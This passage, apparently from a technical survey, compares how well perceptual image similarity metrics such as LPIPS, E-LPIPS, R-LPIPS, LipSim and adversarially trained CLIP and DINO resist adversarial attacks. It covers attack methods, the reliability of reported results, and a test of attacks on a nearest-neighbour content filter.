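2. Shift both images by 0 to 7 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps with a mirror image of the border.
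3. Flip them left to right, flip them top to bottom, and swap their two axes, each with probability one half.
4. Shuffle the three colour channels and multiply each by its own random factor between 0.2 and 1.
5. Run both images through the network and compute the LPIPS distance.

Both images always get the same settings. Even without the brightness factors, which vary continuously, there are about 627,000 possible combinations. If $T$ is the random transformation and $d$ the LPIPS distance, E-LPIPS is the expected value

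$$d_E(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[d(T(x),T(y))\bigr].$$

E-LPIPS also changes the network. LPIPS compares only the last layer at each resolution, while E-LPIPS compares every convolutional layer and the input, so its distance includes a weighted squared pixel difference. Dropout sets a random 1% of the network's responses to zero in each evaluation. Average pooling replaces max pooling, which passes on only the largest response in each small group. With max pooling, an attacker can change the smaller responses freely as long as they stay smaller, but an average depends on all of them.

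One E-LPIPS evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS, or 20% longer if it also computes gradients. When training a network, one random draw per step is usually enough because the errors average out over many steps. For a precise distance, Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 draws, which takes about 330 times as long as one LPIPS evaluation. They advise using the same draws when comparing two images with the same reference, so that chance affects both distances alike.

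Averaging over random transformations only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. E-LPIPS scores 69.16% on the BAPPS 2AFC test, compared with 68.65% for the VGG version of LPIPS and 70.07% for the SqueezeNet version. Kettunen and colleagues fitted the channel weights without the random transformations and used the transformations only in testing.

### Attacks through the transformations

An attacker who knows how E-LPIPS draws its random transformations can still estimate the metric's gradient. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can draw some transformations, compute the gradient through each, and follow the mean. This method is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Every transformation in E-LPIPS is a linear operation on the pixel values, so the attacker can compute the gradient through each one exactly.

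Kettunen and colleagues used this method to repeat both of their attacks on LPIPS. The table gives means over 30 photographs.

| Attack and unit | E-LPIPS | LPIPS, VGG | LPIPS, SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed difference: L2 distance from the source (slightly noisy copy = 1) | 3.0 | 16.2 | 15.2 |
| False difference: distance given by the metric (mean between different photographs = 1) | 0.63 | 3.12 | 1.74 |

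E-LPIPS does much better on both, but it still makes errors. In the false-difference attack, the distance from an original image to a copy with a small pixel change is almost two thirds of the typical distance to an unrelated photograph. Kettunen and colleagues report that the changes are more visible than those in the attacks on LPIPS, despite the same L2 limit. Some of this distance may therefore be correct, but no panel of viewers checked this.

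They also added the parts of E-LPIPS one at a time and repeated the missed-difference attack after each step.

| Version | L2 distance from the source (noisy copy = 1) | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 16.3 | |
| + all layers and average pooling | 14.5 | 11% |
| + shifts, flips and axis swaps | 10.8 | 26% |
| + colour changes | 6.3 | 42% |
| + several scales | 4.6 | 27% |
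| + dropout | 3.0 | 35% |

The parts were added in one fixed order, so these reductions might differ in another order, but in this one, comparing all the layers accounts for little of the gain. The pixel difference in the E-LPIPS distance probably gave the metric little unfair advantage, even though the attack measures success in L2 distance, because the input layer was added at the step that made the smallest difference.

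The dropout step is harder to interpret. Removing 1% of the responses reduced the attack's reach by a third. Dropout may have made the metric sensitive to some changes it had missed, or it may have made the gradients noisier and the search less effective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke several published defences for classifiers, describes a similar defence that dropped random responses at every layer. Its developers had tested it with only a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at each step reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero under an L-infinity limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

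Some evidence for E-LPIPS also comes from tests that aren't attacks. Kettunen and colleagues took ten noisy versions of one image and searched for the image with the smallest total squared distance from all ten under each metric. The LPIPS result looked even less like the ten inputs than their plain pixel average did, while the E-LPIPS result looked much like them. Kettunen and colleagues also trained networks to remove noise and to enlarge photographs, and the results were slightly but consistently better with E-LPIPS. For certain network designs, training with LPIPS sometimes got stuck at strange solutions, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

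### Why averaging might help a metric

Kettunen and colleagues knew that random transformations had failed to protect classifiers. They suggest that the transformations can protect metrics because an attacker must change all of the network's convolutional features, whereas fooling a classifier requires changing only its output. They call the studies behind this explanation preliminary.

The explanation fits missed differences fairly well, because an attacker who wants to change an image a lot while keeping the distance small has to keep the features nearly unchanged in every layer. It fits false differences less well, because the distance is a sum over layers and a large change in a few of them is enough to raise it, although each layer's contribution is limited because the features have length one. Ordinary LPIPS also fails even though it compares several layers.

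The transformations themselves offer a simpler explanation. If $J_T$ is the Jacobian of the features when transformation $T$ comes first, the averaged distance for a small change $v$ is about

$$v^\top\,\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[J_T^\top J_T\bigr]\,v=\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[\|J_Tv\|_2^2\bigr].$$

No term in this average can be negative, so the metric does not respond to $v$ only if it does not respond under practically every transformation. Its strongest response is at most the average of the strongest responses under the separate transformations. Averaging therefore tends to raise the weakest responses and lower the strongest ones.

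In the earlier example of an image with two colour values and $J=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, suppose the two values are first swapped with probability 1/2. Then $J^\top J$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$ without the swap and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,100)$ with it, so the average is $\mathrm{diag}(50.005,\,50.005)$. The metric now responds equally to both values, whereas before the squared responses differed by a factor of 10,000. Averaging helps real networks less, because some weaknesses persist under every flip and shift. An attacker can still look for a direction to which the network is too sensitive under most transformations, just as an attacker can look for a change that lowers a classifier's correct score under most of them.

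Combining three networks did not protect DreamSim, so adding more features isn't enough by itself for protection. In the L-infinity tests by Croce and colleagues, DreamSim did worse than its tuned DINO and OpenCLIP parts did alone. Each of its three networks processes the image once, without random changes, so the attacker faces a single fixed function. E-LPIPS hasn't gone through the same test, so the two designs can't be compared directly.

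*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) provides the closest test of the argument about layers, though in a classifier. It found that an attack on a network's last layer mostly fails to fool its early and middle layers, which supports the idea that changing every layer's output takes extra effort. Its proposed defence combines predictions from many layers over several noisy resolutions of the image, a design similar to E-LPIPS.

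Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the whole combination. With changes limited to 8/255, they lowered its robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. An earlier version of their report gave accuracies near zero, but a bug had made the changes ten times too large. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that the remaining robustness is not trivial and that successful attacks on a strong model often also change what people see. Using many layers thus seems to make attacks harder without preventing them.

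### How far the attack results can be trusted

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), who propose a different repair in *R-LPIPS*, doubt that E-LPIPS is robust because attackers have broken ensemble defences for classifiers. The team did not attack E-LPIPS itself. Their doubt rests on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which tested a defence that resized and padded each image at random. The defence's developers had reduced its accuracy to 32.8% with their strongest attack and thought that an attack covering many more random patterns would be computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced the accuracy to 0.0% using Expectation over Transformation (EoT).

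By itself, this is a weak objection to E-LPIPS, because Kettunen and colleagues already used an EoT attack. A later, more worrying result comes from *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), which built a classifier defence from a pool of 33 kinds of transformation, tuned it to be as robust as possible, and then compared several attacks on it.

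| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EoT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Usual EoT attack | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Their attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

Perturbations were limited to 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Imagenette defence looked strong against the usual EoT attack, but a better loss function and optimizer removed nearly all of its robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues explain this by the variance of the gradients. AutoAttack did worse than the usual EoT attack on both datasets. *DRIFT* (2025) found that older transformation defences again fell to near-zero accuracy against attacks designed for them.

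The attack on E-LPIPS uses the usual EoT method, so its figures of 3.0 and 0.63 are only lower limits on what an attacker can achieve. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was small, so a better attack on E-LPIPS might gain a little or a lot. A useful test would use more than 30 photographs, give the attacker more random draws per step, try several optimizers, and measure how often the attack reverses E-LPIPS's 2AFC choices.

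### A metric built to tolerate misalignment

E-LPIPS shifts both images together, so it doesn't correct a misalignment between them. Ghildyal and Liu addressed that problem with ST-LPIPS, a shift-tolerant version of LPIPS with a modified network. The first layer of AlexNet moves its filters four pixels at a time, and later layers also skip positions. A one-pixel shift can therefore move fine detail onto or off the sampled positions and change the features a great deal, an effect called aliasing.

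ST-LPIPS moves the first filters in smaller steps and blurs the features slightly before discarding any positions. It also pads the image borders more widely, because networks can use the border to locate things in the image. Ghildyal and Liu trained the metric only on aligned images, so that any gain would come from the design. The table shows how often each metric's choice changed in their shift test, on BAPPS images of about 256 by 256 pixels.

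| Metric | 2AFC (%) | Changed at 1 pixel (%) | 2 pixels (%) | 3 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 62.9 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet, retrained in the same way | 70.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| E-LPIPS | 68.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 70.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

After a one-pixel shift, ST-LPIPS changes its choice about a fifth as often as the retrained LPIPS, with almost no loss of accuracy. E-LPIPS does worse than both, and its 5.8% rate doesn't depend on the size of the shift. This suggests that much of the rate comes from its random transformations, which can reverse a close decision even without a shift.

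### Attacks made for LPIPS

Ghildyal and Liu included both metrics in their transfer test, which takes images made to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS and scores them with other metrics. The table shows the percentage of each metric's correct choices that flipped. The last column is for the PieAPP images, which are larger and have clearer human preferences.

| Metric | Warp only | 10 rounds of PGD | 20 rounds of PGD | Warp + 20 rounds of PGD | PieAPP, 20 rounds of PGD |
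|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, VGG | 6 | 19 | 35 | 43 | 11.4 |
| E-LPIPS | 21 | 21 | 26 | 33 | 1.4 |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 4 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 2.3 |
| ST-LPIPS, VGG | 4 | 8 | 18 | 23 | 4.3 |

On the small BAPPS patches, attacks that were not designed for E-LPIPS flip 21% to 33% of its correct choices. The warp alone flips E-LPIPS more than three times as often as the VGG version of LPIPS, on which it is based, but E-LPIPS's rate rises more slowly as the attacks get stronger. Chance reversals from the random transformations would produce this pattern of a high rate under even the mildest attack and little growth after that. They would also be rarer on the clearer PieAPP triplets, where E-LPIPS flips only 1.4% of the time. Measuring their share would require scoring the unaltered images twice with different random draws, and Ghildyal and Liu report no such control.

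ST-LPIPS resists these transferred attacks well on both datasets, possibly because blurring removes some of the fine noise. But it is much less robust to an attacker who has its weights. White-box PGD flipped 48.3% of the AlexNet version's correct choices on the PieAPP images at 256 by 256 pixels and 81.9% at 64 by 64, compared with 73.3% and 84.7% for LPIPS. On the image compression dataset, where many triplets are close calls, PGD flipped at least 99.7% at every size. Ghildyal and Liu did not run a white-box attack on E-LPIPS, so it could have a similar weakness to direct attacks despite its 1.4% result under transferred noise.

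## Tests of metrics hardened by adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacked images to train the metric, whereas E-LPIPS and ST-LPIPS change how the metric processes an image. Its success has depended on which part of the metric is trained. R-LPIPS retrains only the channel weights of LPIPS and gains little robustness. Metrics built on adversarially trained CLIP and DINO networks keep most of their NIGHTS accuracy under attacks that reduce DreamSim's score to almost zero. On BAPPS, though, even the best of them lose more than half of their accuracy.

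### R-LPIPS retrains only the channel weights

Ghazanfari and colleagues made R-LPIPS by fitting LPIPS to the BAPPS votes while an attacker interferes. For a reference $x$, two distorted versions $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the share $h$ of viewers who chose $x_1$, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(G_\theta\bigl(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\bigr),\,h\bigr).$$

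Here $d_w$ is the LPIPS distance with channel weights $w$, $G_\theta$ is the small auxiliary network that predicts the votes, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy from ordinary LPIPS training. The attack adds noise only to $x_0$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $G_\theta$.

The abstract of the R-LPIPS paper says the metric "leverages adversarially trained deep features", but the conclusion explains that the AlexNet backbone stays unchanged, so the features are the same as in LPIPS. Training can lower the weight of a channel that responds strongly to noise, but it can't make the channel respond less. If that channel also helps predict how similar images look to people, lowering its weight reduces accuracy.

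The table gives 2AFC scores on BAPPS, in percent, before and after a PGD attack that changes $x_0$ by up to 8/255. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

| Distortion | LPIPS, before | LPIPS, after | R-LPIPS, before | R-LPIPS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur and so on) | 74.58 | 64.22 | 70.94 | 66.29 |
| Artefacts of neural networks | 83.52 | 70.02 | 83.04 | 75.17 |
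| Enlarging images | 71.36 | 58.92 | 71.77 | 63.28 |
| Deblurring video | 60.92 | 53.68 | 60.83 | 54.85 |
| Colouring photographs | 65.53 | 58.72 | 65.55 | 57.98 |
| Interpolating frames | 63.01 | 53.99 | 63.27 | 56.63 |
| Average | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 62.4 |

The adversarially trained R-LPIPS scores 0.6 points lower than LPIPS on average without an attack and about 2.4 points higher under attack. The gain is largest for neural network artefacts, at about five points, but R-LPIPS does slightly worse than LPIPS on coloured photographs.

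### Smaller distances are weak evidence

The R-LPIPS paper also tests attacks on the distance itself, using photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack alters a copy of each photograph to move its features as far as possible from those of the original, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. Nearly all LPIPS distances rose above 0.5, while R-LPIPS gave the same copies very small distances. When the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly, its distances grew but stayed far below 0.5.

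These histograms look like strong evidence for R-LPIPS, but shrinking the weights could produce the same result. LPIPS is a squared distance, so multiplying every channel weight by a factor $c$ gives

$$d_{cw}(x,y)=c^2\,d_w(x,y).$$

With $c=0.1$, a distance of 0.8 becomes 0.008. Every other distance shrinks by the same factor, including those between unrelated photographs, so the rankings stay the same and the metric is just as easy to fool. The training objective doesn't determine the scale, because the auxiliary network can learn to compensate for changes in it. Kettunen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each attacked distance by the mean distance between different photographs, but the R-LPIPS paper has no such comparison.

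The threshold of 0.5 is also doubtful. Ghazanfari and colleagues take it from the viewer study by Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a version of LPIPS without channel weights or squaring. In that study, viewers answered "different" for 39% of pairs in which colours had changed by up to eight levels. Changes of up to 13 levels may often be visible, and in those cases a tiny distance could mean that the metric failed to register a visible change. The 2AFC scores are better evidence because they don't depend on scale, and they show only a small improvement.

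### Training the backbone with FARE and TeCoA

Croce and colleagues adversarially trained the backbone itself. They took existing CLIP networks, trained them further on attacked ImageNet photographs, and used the cosine distance between the resulting image vectors as a metric. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255. They used two existing training methods, another group's TeCoA and their own FARE. Both were designed to make CLIP more robust, not to improve it as a metric.

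TeCoA relies on the fact that CLIP can classify pictures through text. CLIP turns a phrase such as "A photo of" a given class into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. If $f_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the phrase for class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

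This is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, and it needs a label for every photograph. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ of the original image network and trains a new version $\phi$ with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\bigl\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\bigr\|_2^2.$$

FARE's target for an attacked photograph is the vector that the frozen network gives the clean version, so training needs no labels or text. FARE therefore also works for DINO, which has no text network. The target has to stay fixed because, if it came from the network being trained, that network could reach a loss of zero by giving every image the same vector, which would make the metric useless.

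The fixed target also keeps different images apart. Suppose the loss is at most $\eta^2$ for two images $x$ and $z$. Since $\delta=0$ is one of the allowed changes, the new vector of each image lies within $\eta$ of its original vector, with or without an attack. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\begin{aligned}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2&\le 2\eta,\\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|_2&\ge\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(z)\|_2-2\eta.\end{aligned}$$

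FARE's upper bound limits false differences, and its lower bound preserves most of the original network's separation between the two images. LipSim's Lipschitz limit provides only an upper bound. FARE's bounds aren't certified, however, because the training attack may not find the true maximum and the loss may be larger on new images. The lower bound also doesn't help with pairs that the original network already confused.

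### Hardened metrics under the same attack

Croce and colleagues compared these metrics with earlier ones by running 100 steps of APGD on the reference image. R-CLIP-T and R-CLIP-F are CLIP networks trained with TeCoA and FARE, respectively. Both use ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that the team found slightly better on NIGHTS than transformers of similar size. R-DINO-F is DINO trained with FARE. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

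| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 radius 3 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 | BAPPS, L2 radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
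| R-DINO-F | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| R-CLIP-F | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| R-CLIP-T | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| R-CLIP-T, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 | 20.0 |

(For LipSim under attack on BAPPS, the table uses the averages from the paper's breakdown by distortion. The paper's main table repeats the R-LPIPS figures in that row, apparently by mistake.)

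R-CLIP-T, which was not trained on human votes, loses about ten points on NIGHTS under the L-infinity attack. That attack has the same limit as the one used in training, which favours the metric. The networks were not trained against L2 attacks, so the L2 test is more demanding in this respect, and R-CLIP-T still scores 78.5% on it.

Tuning R-CLIP-T on NIGHTS raised its robust score further, to 87.2%, although the tuning used no attacked images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the tuned metric relies on a small set of features that the earlier training had already made robust. Tuning may also have widened the gap between the two distances in each triplet, so an attacker must move the features farther. Neither effect is enough without a robust backbone, since an ordinary ConvNeXt CLIP tuned the same way scores 95.4% without an attack and 0.0% under either attack.

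Scores under attack are much lower on BAPPS and vary with the distortion. Under the L-infinity attack, R-CLIP-T falls from 86.6% to 45.2% on neural network artefacts and from 67.5% to 11.3% on frame interpolation. Both versions in a BAPPS triplet are altered copies of the same small patch, so their distances from the reference are often close and a small perturbation can reverse their order. The human answers are also less certain. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* notes that BAPPS has only five votes per triplet, while PieAPP has up to 40.

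Some of these flips are probably unavoidable for any metric that closely follows human judgments. Ghildyal and Liu estimated the unavoidable share by including plain L2 distance in their attacks as a baseline. Croce and colleagues' BAPPS results show that robust backbones are still very vulnerable on subtle distortions, but without such a baseline they don't show how many of the flips better training could prevent.

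### Why robust training improved agreement with people

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and it lowered the ConvNeXt CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.8% to 67.1% with TeCoA and to 62.6% with FARE. As a similarity metric, however, the same network improved on NIGHTS, from 87.2% to 92.3% with TeCoA and to 90.6% with FARE. Every CLIP network that Croce and colleagues trained gained at least three points on NIGHTS. DINO started higher, at 90.2%, and gained only 0.7 points.

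FARE's improvement must come from the attacks. The new network starts out identical to the frozen copy, so without attacks the loss would be zero and the network would never change. TeCoA also trains on class labels, which may account for some of its larger gain.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that carry little meaning and leaves those that describe what a picture shows. They cite earlier findings that robust classifiers, like people, rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary classifiers do. This fits the earlier account of singular values. Training against noise weakens the network's strong responses to patterns people barely notice, so the distance depends more on differences they can see. Classifiers may rely on some of those faint patterns to tell similar classes apart, which would explain why classification gets worse while similarity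 judgments improve.

Adversarial training doesn't make networks more human-like in general. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain. The classifiers resembled one another closely but matched the brain poorly. The study used recordings from monkeys, not human judgments of similarity, but its results are evidence against the idea that resisting small changes brings a network's whole representation closer to that of primates.

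The benefit also depends on the task. On THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, the ConvNeXt CLIP scored 50.7% before robust training, 51.2% after FARE and 48.1% after TeCoA. After tuning on NIGHTS, the robust versions had no advantage on that dataset without an attack, scoring 95.0% and 95.3% compared with 95.4% for the ordinary version, but they still led by more than three points on BAPPS. Tuning on human votes can therefore provide much of the accuracy that robust training adds on NIGHTS, but it doesn't make the metric robust to attack.

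### Why R-LPIPS and LipSim look weaker in later tests

In its own paper, R-LPIPS averaged 62.4% on BAPPS under an attack with a limit of 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured 7.0%, even with half that limit. Much of this gap is probably due to a weak attack in the original test. An attack that reversed every choice LPIPS makes would have lowered its average from 69.8% to 30.2%, but the attack in the R-LPIPS paper lowered it only to 59.9%. Gushchin and colleagues used AutoAttack with the same 8/255 limit and reduced the BAPPS score of LPIPS from 74.2% to 13.5%.

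LipSim's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's optimizer. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked its choices on NIGHTS triplets with three methods, all with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, or about 7.7 brightness levels. LipSim scored 75.3% under PGD, 15.8% under PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, and 15.2% under APGD. The metric, triplets and limit were the same, so the PGD score is high mainly because PGD searched poorly for damaging perturbations. The paper still uses PGD for the L-infinity figures in its comparison of LipSim with R-LPIPS.

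Even attacks with the same name can differ in strength. At L2 radius 3, LipSim scored 61.8% under APGD in its own paper. Croce and colleagues, using 100 steps, measured 46.6% and 53.1% for versions trained with margins of 0.2 and 0.5. Neither the R-LPIPS nor the LipSim paper reports the number of steps in its attacks.

Other differences between the tests also matter:

- **The altered image.** The R-LPIPS paper altered one or both of the distorted versions. The LipSim paper and Croce and colleagues altered the reference. The version of R-LPIPS that Croce and colleagues tested had trained against noise on the reference, so a mismatch between training and test doesn't explain its low scores.
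- **Image size.** Croce and colleagues enlarged the BAPPS patches from 64 to 224 pixels a side before adding noise. This gives the attacker about 12 times as many colour values to adjust for the same picture.
- **Scoring.** The original BAPPS scoring gives a metric partial credit for picking the less popular version. The scores of 0.0% in the later test are possible only if such a choice counts for nothing. This probably also explains why R-LPIPS scores 72.8% there without an attack, compared with 69.2% in its own paper.

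The ranking within Croce and colleagues' table is more reliable than any comparison between papers, because every metric there faced the same attack. The ranking could still change, since an attack designed for one of these metrics might lower its score and leave the others unchanged.

### Checks for hidden gradients

A metric can also look robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, as happened with several defences for image classifiers. Croce and colleagues made three checks:

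1. They increased the attack limit until the robust score reached zero. A sound attack must eventually get there, because with a large enough limit the attacker can turn the reference into a copy of the wrong version.
2. They ran APGD for up to 1,000 steps on R-CLIP-F. The NIGHTS score under the L-infinity attack stayed at 74.3% from 50 steps onwards. Under the L2 attack it fell from 66.1% at 100 steps to 65.6% at 1,000.
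3. They ran Square Attack, which uses only the metric's outputs, with 5,000 queries after APGD. It found no further failures. If the gradients had been hiding easy failures, a search that ignores them might have found some.

These checks make it unlikely that R-CLIP-F only appears robust. It also has no random parts, so attacks on it avoid the noisy gradients that made some transformation defences look strong. But the longer runs and Square Attack covered only the untuned FARE version. An attack with a different loss function might also succeed where longer runs of the same optimizer fail. Sitawarin and colleagues changed both the loss and the optimizer to break a defence that had resisted the usual attack.

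### Robust metrics since mid-2025

BiRQA, a 2026 metric by Gushchin and colleagues, is trained with a new method called anchored adversarial training. Noise can slightly lower an image's true quality, which makes the original rating a little wrong for the attacked copy. The method allows for this error because it needs only the approximate order of the ratings.

In each training batch, half of the images stay clean and serve as anchors, and an attack alters the rest. The loss then penalizes an attacked image if its predicted rating leaves the interval between its two nearest anchors. Let $\tilde{y}_j$ be the predicted rating of attacked image $j$, let $a$ and $b$ be the nearest anchors with lower and higher true ratings, and let $R$ be the range of true ratings in the batch. The penalty is

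$$\ell_j=\frac{1}{R}\max\bigl\{0,\;\tilde{y}_j-\tilde{y}_b,\;\tilde{y}_a-\tilde{y}_j\bigr\}.$$

Suppose each anchor's prediction is off by at most $e$, the anchors' true ratings lie within $\eta$ of the image's true rating $y_j$, and the penalty is at most $\tau$. The prediction then exceeds $\tilde{y}_b$ by at most $R\tau$. Since $\tilde{y}_b$ is at most $y_b+e$, and $y_b$ is at most $y_j+\eta$, the prediction is at most $y_j+\eta+e+R\tau$. The same argument with anchor $a$ limits how low it can go, so

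$$|\tilde{y}_j-y_j|\le e+\eta+R\tau.$$

In the paper's example, with ratings from 0 to 10, $e=0.1$, $\eta=0.25$ and $\tau=0.01$, the error is at most 0.45. This bound holds only when the penalty is small, and the penalty is measured only on the attacked images produced during training. A stronger attack or a new image can make the penalty large, so Gushchin and colleagues go too far in describing this as a provable bound on the error for any adversarial example. Unlike LipSim's certificate, it can't rule out a successful attack on the finished metric.

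The table compares this method with plain adversarial training and with an earlier method that also adjusts the ratings of attacked images. All three were trained with ten steps of PGD and tested under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The KADID-10k columns show rank correlation with human ratings.

| Metric and training | BAPPS, no attack (%) | BAPPS, attacked (%) | KADID-10k, no attack | KADID-10k, attacked |
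|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, ordinary | 74.2 | 13.5 | 0.893 | 0.239 |
| LPIPS, plain adversarial | 72.8 | 29.8 | 0.858 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS, adjusted ratings | 72.9 | 41.2 | 0.852 | 0.481 |
| LPIPS, anchored | 73.6 | 45.9 | 0.860 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA, ordinary | 79.4 | 37.6 | 0.954 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA, anchored | 78.2 | 58.0 | 0.941 | 0.597 |

The anchored versions do best under attack and lose little accuracy without one. For LPIPS, adjusting the ratings accounts for most of the improvement on KADID-10k, and anchoring adds about 0.05. Plain adversarial training has little effect there, which suggests that how the ratings are treated matters more than simply training on attacked images. The best result under attack on BAPPS, 58.0%, is still 20 points below the score without an attack.

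These figures aren't comparable with those for the robust CLIP networks. Under plain adversarial training, LPIPS keeps 29.8% here at 8/255, while R-LPIPS kept 7.0% in the other test at 4/255. A limit of 8/255 also allows many changes that people notice, so a metric trained to ignore all of them would miss real differences. Anchoring reduces this risk by letting the rating move a little, but nobody has tested with viewers whether it moves by the right amount.

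*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a distance from several layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and uses it to find meaningful changes to an image that alter a classifier's decision. *FS-IQA* (2025) applies certified smoothing to the features of image quality metrics.

### What feature inversion shows about missed differences

Most of these experiments measure how often small pixel changes reverse a ranking or create a false difference. They say little about whether two plainly different pictures can receive nearly the same features. Feature inversion gives some evidence on this. Given only the features $\phi(x)$ of a photograph, an optimizer searches for an image $\hat{x}$ that solves

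$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;\cos\bigl(\phi(\hat{x}),\,\phi(x)\bigr).$$

Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image with faint noise and ran 500 steps of APGD, staying within an L2 radius of 100 of that image. This allows an average change of about 66 brightness levels per colour value. For ordinary CLIP, the search ended in the meaningless noise described earlier, so the metric clearly missed a difference. For R-CLIP-F and R-CLIP-T, it produced recognizable versions of the original photographs, with the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small text. Changing the starting noise mainly shifted the resulting images slightly or mirrored them. For R-DINO-F, the search also recovered the originals' features, but often with a pattern of square patches.

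The team then inverted 100 photographs with each network and used the other networks to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. CLIP's reconstructions scored 0.99 with CLIP itself, but 0.34 with R-CLIP-F and 0.07 with ordinary DINO. They scored 0.64 with R-CLIP-T, even though they look like noise. The comparison has no scores for unrelated photographs, so it is hard to say whether 0.64 is high. R-CLIP-F's reconstructions scored 0.43 with DINO, which supports the impression that the robust networks' reconstructions are better, since DINO had no part in making them. No panel of viewers judged the images.

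Good reconstructions also don't prove that every image with similar features looks like the original. The ConvNeXt networks reduce an image of 150,528 colour values to 640 numbers, so at any image, at least 149,888 dimensions of pixel space have no first-order effect on the features. The gradient has no component in those dimensions, so nothing pushes an optimizer that starts from grey and only follows the gradient to add anything there. An attacker looking for a difference the metric misses would add something there deliberately. Kettunen and colleagues' missed-difference attack would be a more direct test, but Croce and colleagues did not run one like it on their robust networks.

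## Attacks on metrics in content filters, image search and model training

A content filter or search engine uses a perceptual distance to make a decision, such as whether to block an upload or which pictures to list first. Attackers often know only part of the system. In laboratory tests on public models, attackers with such partial knowledge have still changed most decisions made with ordinary metrics, but metrics with adversarially trained backbones have been much more resistant. The test set-ups are realistic, but none involved an attack on a working service.

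### Filters for unsafe images

Croce and colleagues built a simple filter for sexually explicit images. It gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 reference images (500 explicit, 500 neutral and 500 suggestive). The suggestive images form a buffer class for uncertain cases. In this grey-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients through the metric and has a few neutral images, but never sees the reference set.

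The table shows what happened to explicit images, in percent, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Metric | Labelled explicit, no attack | Labelled explicit, attacked | Put in the buffer, attacked | Passed as neutral, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 91.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 89.0 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 65.8 | 26.2 | 23.6 | 50.2 |
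| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| R-DINO-F | 84.4 | 67.1 | 6.0 | 26.9 |
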